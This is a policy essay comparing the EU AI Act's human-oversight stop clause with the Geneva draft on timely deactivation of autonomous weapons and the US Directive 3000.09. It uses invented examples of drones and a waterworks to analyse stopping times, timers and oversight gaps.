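# Stopping a machine in time: deactivation rules for autonomous weapons and the stop clause in Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act

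## The two rules and four questions to ask of them

Lawmakers and diplomats have recently tried to write rules for stopping machines that work on their own. Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which is law and covers civilian systems, requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to intervene in it or halt it. In Geneva, states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 parties, have spent years working on common language about autonomous weapons. That language includes a line on deactivating the weapons in time, but the line has no legal force.

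### The AI Act and its stop clause

The AI Act is an EU regulation of 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure in cases such as chatbots, and leaves most other software alone. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit or running critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law covers and an outside body must check before sale, such as a lift or a medical device.

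The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer.

Article 14, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

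Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies; to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily; to interpret the output; and to disregard, override or reverse it in a particular case. The last item, letter (e), is the stop clause. Overseers must be able "to intervene in the operation of the high-risk AI system" or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define a safe state.

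All this is binding, though providers do not have to comply yet. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing last updated in October 2026, this year's amendments mean that providers must comply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was missing technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management.

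### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva draft

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. For example, some naval guns have an automatic mode that fires at incoming missiles, and some drones circle over an area until they detect a radar and then dive on it. UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS).

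International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs the use of autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and refrain from attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, including calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. These duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not on the weapon.

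CCW parties discuss LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which worked for over two years from a draft that its chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a LAWS much as above, and adds that a weapon still counts if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It says that to secure this, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human. They should also ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and/or contain mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could apparently satisfy that requirement with a timer and no stop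 command.

The verb throughout this list is "should", and the draft's header made every formulation provisional until the Group agreed on the whole. The Group did so on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes. The wording had changed by then. Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to retain the ability "to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, which was then still in the text. The transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers a meeting the week after adoption, where Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The December 2025 wording is therefore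 one stage in a negotiation, useful here because it ties deactivation to time.

Adoption did not make the text law either. On 3 September, France reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal added that they were not developing new international law, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The next day, Türkiye stated for the record that it joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. On 21 November the CCW parties agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. Most states favour a binding one, while the United States and Russia are reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries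 open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

So a state would not break any rule just by ignoring the line on deactivation. It could still break IHL if its forces had no way to stop a weapon and therefore completed an attack they had a duty to call off.

### Why the two rules never meet

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. The main reasons in the recitals are that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sells the same navigation software to surveyors and to an air force, the civilian version must comply with the Act.

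Article 14 therefore does not apply to targeting systems, and neither the Geneva draft nor any other weapons rule sets requirements for civilian providers, such as the maker of a bank's credit-scoring tool. We can still compare how people write such rules and what happened when someone tried to stop a machine.

The two texts have enough in common to make the comparison worthwhile. Both treat automation bias as a problem, call for interfaces that people can use, and expect the people in charge to understand what the system can and cannot do. Some participants in the weapons debate have already looked to the EU's AI Act for ideas. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September session that compared the Act with South Korea's AI law to see how "human judgment and control" might work in practice. On timing, the weapons debate has more to offer the AI Act than the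 reverse, since armed forces have decades of experience with automatic weapons and with accidents involving them.

The comparison has limits. An enemy may jam the link that carries a stop command, or forge the command, whereas most civilian deployers face no such opponent. Stopping a weapon will also usually harm fewer people than letting it keep firing (a ship under missile attack is an exception), but a hospital cannot assume that stopping a machine that helps a patient breathe is safer than leaving it on.

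### Intervening, halting, deactivating and aborting

Rules and commentators use several words for stopping that have different meanings. An office printer with ten jobs in its queue can illustrate the differences.

Someone who switches a printer from colour to black and white halfway through a job intervenes, because the printer keeps running but does something different. Pressing pause interrupts or halts the printer, which keeps its queue in memory and resumes when someone presses the button again. Switching it off at the wall deactivates it, and nothing prints until somebody switches it back on. Cancelling one job, such as a 200-page report sent by mistake, aborts that job while the others continue.

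Each of these leaves something undone. After a pause, the unwanted report is still in the queue. After an abort, the printer can accept the same report again. Cutting the power in the middle of a page may leave paper jammed between hot rollers, so the printer has stopped but is hardly in a safe state. And if the first forty pages have already been mailed, stopping the printer won't bring them back.

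The AI Act's stop clause uses "intervene" and "interrupt". The Geneva draft uses "deactivated", which is a stronger condition because a deactivated weapon must wait for a person to reactivate it. Neither provision mentions aborting. The closest equivalent in Article 14 is the separate ability to override or reverse an output.

### The four questions

Four questions bring out what any stop rule leaves open, and they apply equally to an accident in which somebody reached for the controls.

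1. **How quickly must the stop work?** The Geneva draft has the word "timely" and no figure. Article 14(4)(e) has no word about time at all.

2. **What is a safe halted state?** A parked car is normally safe, but the same car is not safe if it stops on a level crossing. The answer depends on where the system is and what other people rely on it to do.

3. **What happens to actions already under way?** By the time the stop arrives, the system may have launched a missile, placed a trade or sent a letter refusing someone a benefit. Halting the system leaves all of these in motion unless someone can abort or reverse them separately.

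4. **What if the machine acts faster than people?** A person with a button may then be no safeguard. The alternatives are limits that people set in advance, such as a maximum number of engagements or a fixed running time, and automatic cut-offs.

### The arithmetic of a stop

The first and last of these questions come down to a sum. The total stopping time has four parts:

total stopping time = noticing + deciding + sending the command + stopping

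The time to harm runs from the first sign of a problem to the damage. A stop prevents the damage only if the total stopping time is shorter than the time to harm.

In an invented example, an AI system controls the pumps of a waterworks and begins to raise the pressure by mistake. The first sign is a climbing number on a screen, and a pipe will burst 60 seconds later. The operator has other screens to watch and takes 50 seconds to notice, then 12 seconds to decide that the reading is real and that shutting down is right. The command takes 2 seconds to reach the pumps, which take 6 seconds to run down. The table lists the times in seconds for this case and three possible improvements.

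| Invented design | Noticing | Deciding | Sending | Stopping | Total | Against 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 70 | 10 too late |
| Instant command | 50 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 68 | 8 too late |
| Instant command and instant stop | 50 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 2 too late |
| Alarm added, original button | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 20 to spare |

Even a button that stopped the pumps instantly would not prevent the damage, because the operator takes 62 seconds to notice the problem and decide to act, which is longer than the time to harm. An alarm that cut the noticing time to 20 seconds would prevent it, even with the old button.

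Where harm builds up gradually, a late stop still prevents some of it. Suppose the burst pipe loses 30 litres a second until the pumps stop turning. The original design then spills 300 litres, the instant command spills 240, and the alarm prevents the spill. The same applies to a system that sends out wrong decisions one after another. Stopping it a second sooner spares some people a wrong letter, though not the first recipients.

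An alarm that sounds at the slightest rise in pressure will often be false, and operators who have sat through fifty false alarms may take longer to decide about the next one, or ignore it. Automation bias has a similar effect, because an operator who assumes the system is right looks at the screen less and doubts the reading more. The time for deciding also depends on who has the authority to stop the system. If the operator must first telephone a supervisor, that time includes the call.

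People have less time to stop a machine when they can't call back its actions. If a weapon launches a missile that no one can abort, the stop has to take effect before the launch, however long the missile takes to arrive.

The stop clause in Article 14 mainly covers the last two parts of the sum, sending the command and stopping. Noticing and deciding depend more on monitoring for anomalies, resisting automation bias and interpreting the output, which the same paragraph also lists. A provider could therefore fit an excellent stop button and still leave the overseer with no real chance of using it in time. Drafters might prefer a word like "timely" to a number because the time available varies between systems. Stopping within forty seconds would be easily fast enough for the invented waterworks with its alarm but far too slow for a gun that fires within two seconds of detecting a target.

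## The Geneva talks and timely deactivation of autonomous weapons

The word "timely" was used in the weapons debate for years before it appeared in the Geneva draft. Article 36, a British campaign group, is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons for legality, which is unrelated to the AI Act. The group introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In 2016 it said such control should include timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention.

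That element covers two moments, judgement and intervention. Judgement has to come close enough to the attack that the facts behind it still hold. If a commander approves an attack on a road at six in the morning and the weapon starts searching at noon, the approval rests on information that is six hours old. Intervention comes later, when the weapon is already running and something has gone wrong or changed.

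The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, took a similar position in May 2021, when it recommended that states adopt binding rules. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and requirements that people be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it.

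Much of that list, including deactivation, reappears in the Geneva draft of December 2025, but supervision does not. Under the draft, somebody may need to be able to switch a weapon off, but nobody has to watch it, and a person who isn't watching can take a very long time to notice a problem.

In a briefing on the chair's draft of late 2024, the campaign group Article 36 (2025) named two major omissions: a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects where they use it, and a serious treatment of weapons that target people. Neither is about stopping a weapon, although the first affects how soon a user would recognise the need to stop one.

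### Paragraph 7D of the December draft

The deactivation measure is item D of the five in Box III, paragraph 7 of the draft by the GGE on LAWS. It covers timely deactivation "and/or" "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms". The convention's protocol on landmines uses the same three terms. A self-destructing mine destroys itself, a self-neutralising one makes itself inoperable, and a self-deactivating one stops working when it runs out of something it needs, such as battery power.

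Three invented drones show how much room "and/or" leaves. All of them circle over an area and dive on vehicles they classify as military.

- Drone A has a radio link, and its operator can switch it off at any moment. It has no timer.
- Drone B has no receiver. After launch nobody can contact it, and it destroys itself after 40 minutes.
- Drone C has the link and the timer.

All three designs satisfy the measure. A design fails only if nobody can switch it off in time and it never switches itself off.

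Drone B is the troubling case. Suppose that five minutes after launch a convoy of ambulances drives into the area, and the drone's software can't tell an ambulance from an army truck. Nobody can stop the drone for the remaining 35 minutes. The attacker still has a duty to call off the attack, but has chosen a weapon that makes this impossible.

There is a reasonable case for accepting timers, though, because they don't depend on a signal getting through. If an enemy jams Drone A's link, nobody can stop the drone and it has no end time, which is worse than Drone B. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require every autonomous weapon to be built like Drone C, so that the timer would still deactivate it if the link failed. It would also rule out every weapon that is deliberately silent after launch, which armed forces like because there is no link for an enemy to jam or hijack.

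Besides having no figure, "timely" has no benchmark in the draft. At least three are possible:

1. The stop takes effect before any harm occurs.
2. It takes effect before the weapon's next engagement.
3. It takes effect before the attack's effects go beyond what the commander anticipated.

The third benchmark fits the rest of the draft best, because Box III also prohibits using LAWS whose effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. But a delegation could defend any of the three, and they give very different results. A one-minute stop may meet the third benchmark for a weapon circling over an empty desert and fail the first two for the same weapon over a town.

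The draft also does not specify the point from which deactivation time is measured. If "timely" describes only how fast the weapon responds to a command, a military could meet the standard with a weapon that shuts down in half a second and an operator who takes ten minutes to notice a problem. The same arrangement would fail if the time were measured from the first sign of trouble.

The word "timely" also applies only to the first half of the sentence, so paragraph 7D does not limit how long a self-destruct timer may run. A one-month timer would satisfy it as well as a 40-minute one. Because the measure concerns the weapon as a whole, an operator who deactivates a drone two seconds after it fires a missile has complied with 7D, even though the missile is still in flight.

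### Limits that hold when nobody can stop the weapon

The limits in paragraph 7B on targets, duration, area and number of engagements cover some of these gaps. Commanders set them before launch, so the limits work without a communications link, an operator or time to react.

A fourth invented drone illustrates the difference. It carries 12 small munitions and strikes every 20 seconds. A sensor fault makes it hit the wrong vehicles from the first strike. Its operator needs 90 seconds from that strike to notice the error, decide to stop the drone and shut it down.

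| Invented situation | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|
| Link works, no other limit | 5 |
| Link jammed, no other limit | 12 |
| Link jammed, timer ends the mission 170 seconds after the first wrong strike | 9 |
| Link works, limit of two engagements | 2 |
| Link jammed, limit of two engagements | 2 |

The operator's stop saves seven of the twelve, but it depends on the link. The limit of two engagements gives the same result whether or not the link works, but it would also send the drone home after two correct strikes, a drawback for a commander facing a column of forty tanks. The limits on duration and area also cap the damage at a level someone chose in advance, whatever happens afterwards.

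Paragraph 7C deals with a different problem, weapons that change their own mission without a human. An operator who approved a search for tanks in one valley judges the weapon's behaviour against that instruction. If the weapon could extend its search to the next valley or add trucks to its list, the operator might see it attack a truck and be unable to tell whether it had malfunctioned or changed its mission. The commander's legal judgement would also be out of date, since it concerned tanks in the first valley.

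7C does not help when a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank, because the weapon has not changed any parameter. It is following its instructions but has misidentified the target, so only the limits in 7B or a stop under 7D can contain the harm.

### The text from January to September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, gathered reactions to the December draft early in the year. On 28 January, he presented his changes to observers, including non-member states and civil society groups, at an online consultation (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The Group then met from 2 to 6 March, and he issued another version on 5 June.

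On 7 July the text became a draft final report with numbered paragraphs, and the numbering changed several times after that. UNODA lists the successive documents, and the statements of the chair and the delegations show roughly where the control measures appeared in each.

| Date (2025–26) | Version | Place of the control measures | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December | Rolling text | Box III, 7A–E; deactivation is D | Starting point |
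| 7 July | Draft final report | Paragraph 36(a)–(d); deactivation is last | Fifth measure, on a defined perimeter and military objects, gone |
| 1 September | Chair's suggestions | Paragraph 38(a)–(d) | Number of engagements dropped |
| 3 September | Revised draft | Paragraph 37, with one measure split in two | Mostly wording |
| 4 September | Text shortly before adoption | Paragraph 36, probably with deactivation as (e) | Last informal changes |

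The letter in the last row is an inference. On the final day, Türkiye referred to the measure on mission parameters as 36D, and deactivation came directly after that measure in the earlier versions.

The change of 1 September matters most for stopping a weapon in time. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, the chair said he had deleted the limit on the number of engagements to streamline the text, and because delegations did not agree that it was needed when the same measure already limited the scale of the operation. Türkiye supported the deletion, arguing that such a limit is hard to apply to operations in which many platforms act together, because nobody can sensibly fix the number in advance. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, replied that it struggled to see why a state wishing to uphold the law would not consider such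 a limit, and that a system capable of unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

Türkiye's objection is reasonable for swarms. If fifty drones divide targets among themselves, a limit of two strikes per drone permits a hundred strikes, and a limit for the whole swarm requires the drones to keep count over a link that an enemy may jam. Limiting scale in some other way could work better. The objection is much weaker for a single weapon, and a limit on "scale" without a number leaves the commander to decide what it means.

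On 3 September the chair deleted one paragraph outright, the former paragraph 34, which stemmed from the December provision that states shall refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, he explained that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and Cuba, among others, regretted the deletion. The changes he described to the measures themselves were mainly stylistic, such as replacing "substantially" with "material" for changes to a weapon's mission.

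The chair suspended the formal session on 4 September, proposing to "stop the clock" and meet again at 7.30 p.m. The Group's adoption is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

### Did the deactivation measure survive?

The deactivation measure probably survived into the adopted report, though the evidence is indirect. When the chair walked delegations through the revised measures on 3 September, he mentioned no change to deactivation. Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted report lists what the final text lost, and deactivation isn't on the list. The organisation had publicly asked states to keep the measure four days earlier, so it would have had reason to mention its removal.

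That list omits the number of engagements and the deleted provision on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons, whose loss several delegations had openly regretted. Delegations also negotiated the control paragraphs informally on the last two evenings, so the wording may have changed even if the measure stayed. Human Rights Watch summed up the July draft with the words "deactivate or neutralize", which suggests that the draft still offered the choice between a command and a built-in mechanism. Quotations of the measure should use the adopted wording, which is in the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, rather than the December draft.

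Two of the losses that Human Rights Watch lists affect deactivation however the measure is worded. One is that the final version removed references to design and development. The December draft had required states to take all the measures into account when designing, developing and using LAWS. This is essential for a stop function, because instructions to the soldier who launches the weapon cannot make up for a missing receiver. States that want to apply the measure must therefore do so when they order the weapon, even though the final text no longer mentions design and development.

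The text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An operator who knows how a weapon normally behaves can recognise odd behaviour quickly. When the weapon's normal behaviour is hard to predict, the operator takes longer to notice a problem and decide what to do, so the stop comes later.

The adopted characterisation of LAWS also limits the measure, because it excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. On the last day, the chair stated for the record, in the United Nations transcript, that such a group means something like a particular formation that the personnel identified. If they specify only a category and let the system choose within it, the weapon still counts as a LAWS. Three days earlier, Norway had given the example of a convoy of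 enemy tanks moving down a particular road as a specific group, as opposed to enemy vehicles in general.

The text, including its deactivation measure, therefore seems not to cover a missile launched at that convoy, even if nobody can call the missile back. This has some logic, because a person has chosen the target. But even then, circumstances can change between launch and impact, and the need to stop is the same.

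### Arguments for and against

Those who supported keeping deactivation mostly did so by supporting the whole set of measures. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the four measures in the July draft essential because they give practical guidance on exercising human judgement and control, and insisted that states must preserve the measures' level of detail. Stop Killer Robots called the same four crucial to the text's value, and the European Union supported including them.

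The ICRC also wanted to go further than the draft. It proposed banning LAWS triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Its example of an object that is not military by nature is a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for transport and then return. The bus is protected again once it is returned, so somebody would need to stop a weapon that was still looking for it. Limiting targets in this way makes the stop less important, because a target's status is less likely to change while the weapon is searching.

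Opponents of stronger language objected more to the paragraphs around the deactivation measure than to the measure itself. Türkiye, which gave the most detailed response on 1 September, asked for changes to the measures on scale and mission parameters but not to the one on deactivation. The United States, speaking later that morning, concentrated on the framework and left its comments on the individual measures for another time.

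That framework could still weaken deactivation. The American delegation argued that control and human judgement are components of complying with IHL, not legal standards, so it could not accept a standard that requires a set of measures, only an explanation of how such measures help to implement the existing rules on attacks. On this view, a commander who can comply with IHL without a stop command has no separate duty to have one. The United States added that control can be direct or indirect and can include steps taken before the weapon is used, and that militaries have built automated controls into weapons for decades.

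This position explains why such states found a text with "and/or" easier to accept than one with "and". A self-destruct timer counts as control if control includes what engineers and commanders set up beforehand, but only the link counts if control means that a person can act while the weapon is running.

Delegations argued about the word order for the same reason. In March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", to which many delegations objected (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). By September the chair had changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", because some delegations thought that "human" directly before "control" caused ambiguity. The United States welcomed the change. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but could accept the new order because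 the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both words.

In March, Pakistan responded to the argument that existing law contains no such terms. It contended that states should judge the safeguards by whether they can meet the challenges of this century, not by whether the words had appeared in IHL before. Pakistan's argument is persuasive for a text meant to guide future rules, but it has less force against a government that opposes them, as Russia does.

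India's objection was more practical. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 3 September, India thought the paragraphs on human judgement were in good shape but that the measures in paragraph 37 needed more discussion, partly so that militaries could implement them. India did not single out deactivation, but that measure would be a natural one to discuss because "timely" is so imprecise.

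Electronic warfare raises the hardest practical problem for a stop command, because jamming makes a remote stop impossible. Türkiye brought up electronic warfare when discussing mission parameters, and wanted weapons to keep enough autonomy to defend themselves, navigate safely and finish their mission when an enemy disrupts their communications. A weapon designed for those conditions would keep operating even when nobody could send it a stop command.

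A designer has to decide whether a weapon that loses its communications link should continue, fly home, or deactivate itself. Deactivation protects civilians best, but it lets the enemy disable drones by jamming the signal. None of the five measures in the December draft specifies which option to choose. A weapon that continues for another hour and then self-destructs would meet 7D, and so would one that shuts down at once.

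### Türkiye's statement on constant control

Before the final session on 4 September, Türkiye put several understandings on record. One was that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also read the measure on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a human had already authorised.

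On 1 September, Türkiye asked the chair to restore an earlier sentence to the effect that control does not imply constant direct human control. The sentence stayed out of the text, and Türkiye's statement three days later looks like an attempt to secure the same reading without it.

Nobody in that exchange was arguing for continuous manual control. Stop Killer Robots had accepted on 1 September that meaningful human control does not require constant direct control over systems. Campaigners demand that people be able to limit the weapon, understand it and answer for what it does.

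The reading still has consequences for timely deactivation. An operator can deactivate a weapon without controlling it constantly, but has to notice a fault soon enough to stop the weapon in time. If an operator launches ten drones and then turns to other work, noticing a fault may take minutes or hours, even if every drone has a perfect off switch. A rule that permits intermittent attention and demands a timely stop therefore needs a way to bring the operator's attention back, such as an alarm or a weapon that pauses for approval before each new target. The December draft calls for understandable interfaces and training, but not for alarms or pauses of this kind.

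Türkiye's other reservation applies to the whole text. On 1 September it interpreted the phrase "include inter alia" to mean that the measures are examples, not a checklist, and cautioned against suggestions to make them mandatory. On that reading, a state could accept the text and use none of the listed measures, provided it exercised control in some other way.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

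The Group attached two recommendations to its report: that the parties to the convention consider and endorse the elements at their Review Conference in November, and that they decide by consensus how the work should continue. States disagreed over the second. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, Austria warned that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve anything and asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia welcomed the report but wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion, and stressed what it regards as the big advantages of LAWS, including less harm in war. The United Kingdom and China each spoke of a new mandate that all could accept, but did not commit to a treaty.

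The ICRC hoped for negotiations in 2027, and support for them had grown quickly over the year. Varella counted more than 40 states in favour of moving to negotiations at the start of the March session and over 70 at its end. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the convention, or about 55% of its 128 parties. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots announced a higher number in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

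The diplomats failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The talks required consensus, so even a large majority could not carry the decision. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that the agreement of 21 November gives experts two years to draw up a text and leaves open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

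The experts can therefore return to the deactivation measure. Two short additions would make it much stricter. One would require the weapon to have both a command link and a built-in cut-off, and the other would set a benchmark for "timely", such as before the next engagement. Either addition would force some states to change weapons they may already have or want, and any one of those states can block consensus.

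## US Directive 3000.09 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Geneva draft calls for "timely" deactivation but sets no benchmark. The US military has had a benchmark of sorts since 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to its staff and forces, so it has more authority within the US military than the Geneva draft has over any state. However, the leadership can rewrite it or waive parts of it.

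The January 2023 version of *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) covers weapons from design to use. It defines an autonomous weapon much as the Geneva draft does, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator guides by hand. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, called this the first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revision did not radically change the policy and was an inadequate response to the risks.

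On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire. Gallego (2026) listed the requirement that weapons "allow for termination" among the safeguards of the 2023 text. The Senate's draft defence bill would put human judgement over such weapons into law, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what that judgement would look like.

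The presidential memorandum also limits who may shut a system down. It requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system the armed forces depend on. A manufacturer that found a dangerous fault in its own software could therefore warn the military but could not shut the system down itself.

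### Time limits, controls and supervision

Three parts of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 concern stopping a weapon. One requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

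Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar within 20 minutes, inside an area of 10 km by 10 km. If the drone has not found the radar by then, it must end the search unless an operator grants it more time. If an enemy has jammed the link, the drone cannot request more time and must end the search.

The directive's limits on time and area are stricter than those in the December draft in Geneva. A drone with a one-month self-destruct timer could satisfy the Geneva draft, but it would meet the directive only if the commander intended the search to last a month. Like the Geneva limits, they work without anyone watching. But the weapon checks only time and location, so these limits would not stop a drone that mistakes a school bus for a radar truck in the third minute of its search, well inside its permitted area.

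The 2012 version also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost its communications link did not start selecting new targets on its own. The 2023 text has no such sentence.

The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, for instance because the controls show which actions the operators need to perform and which the system will perform. The controls must give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The directive sets no time limit for any of this. Because it refers to functions, an operator might switch off automatic firing and leave the radar running, which would be a way to intervene without deactivating the whole weapon.

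The directive's timing benchmark is in its glossary, which defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements, even if the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers this the closest match to the common term "human on the loop", which describes a person who watches the system and can step in. A human "in the loop" has to approve each engagement.

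### A deadline set by the outcome

The phrase about unacceptable damage sets the deadline for stopping the weapon according to the damage it would cause. An engineer has to work out how long a weapon that has gone wrong could keep operating before the harm becomes unacceptable, and then make sure the operator can stop it sooner.

Unlike a fixed time limit, the outcome test gives sensible results for different weapons. A 15-second limit would be needlessly strict for a gun on an empty desert range, but too long for a missile battery that can launch at an airliner five seconds after misidentifying it.

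The directive's wording also counts the total stopping time, so a fast button can't make up for an operator who is slow to see the problem. The words "including in the event of a weapon system failure" help too, because people most need the stop when the weapon is broken.

The difficulty is that the directive does not define "unacceptable". Its definition of an unintended engagement gives a hint, because it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. What counts as unacceptable therefore depends partly on what the commander will tolerate, and some damage before the stop may be acceptable. That might be reasonable for a gun that fires hundreds of rounds, but even one wrong missile launch at a crewed aircraft is too much.

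The phrase is also part of a definition, so the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to meet it. It mostly affects which weapons need senior approval. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from both reviews if they engage objects rather than people and defend a base, a crewed vehicle or ship, or a deployed drone against certain attacks, such as sudden or massed ones. These weapons must still be tested. For other weapons, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need.

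So the weapons that leave the least time for human supervision get lighter senior review because humans supervise them. The exemption is based partly on experience, since armed forces have used automatic defences for decades, and the targets are mostly missiles. But it depends on operators being able to supervise the weapon in practice, while the word "designed" in the definition refers only to how engineers built it.

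### The "governable" principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to AI in weapons. Under the "governable" principle, the department will engineer AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". The version proposed in 2019 by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, referred to "human or automated" disengagement. The adopted wording omits that phrase, so it doesn't specify who or what stops the system.

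NATO's AI strategy includes a similar principle, governability, which calls for the ability to take steps, such as disengaging or deactivating a system, when it shows unintended behaviour. The alliance's principles date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, extended the idea beyond the alliance. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, which is not binding. The February text said that states should design military AI with the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The November 2023 text was looser, saying that states should have safeguards such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example" by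 disengaging or deactivating the system. A state could now choose another response, such as confining the system to a smaller area.

Disengaging is weaker than deactivating, because a weapon that only breaks off its current engagement may select another target a minute later. None of the three texts mentions speed, so on timing they are weaker than the directive's definition of operator supervision.

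They also share a trigger, unintended behaviour, which a person or machine has to recognise. That is easy if a drone flies off in the wrong direction, but much harder if the system is working as usual from a wrong reading.

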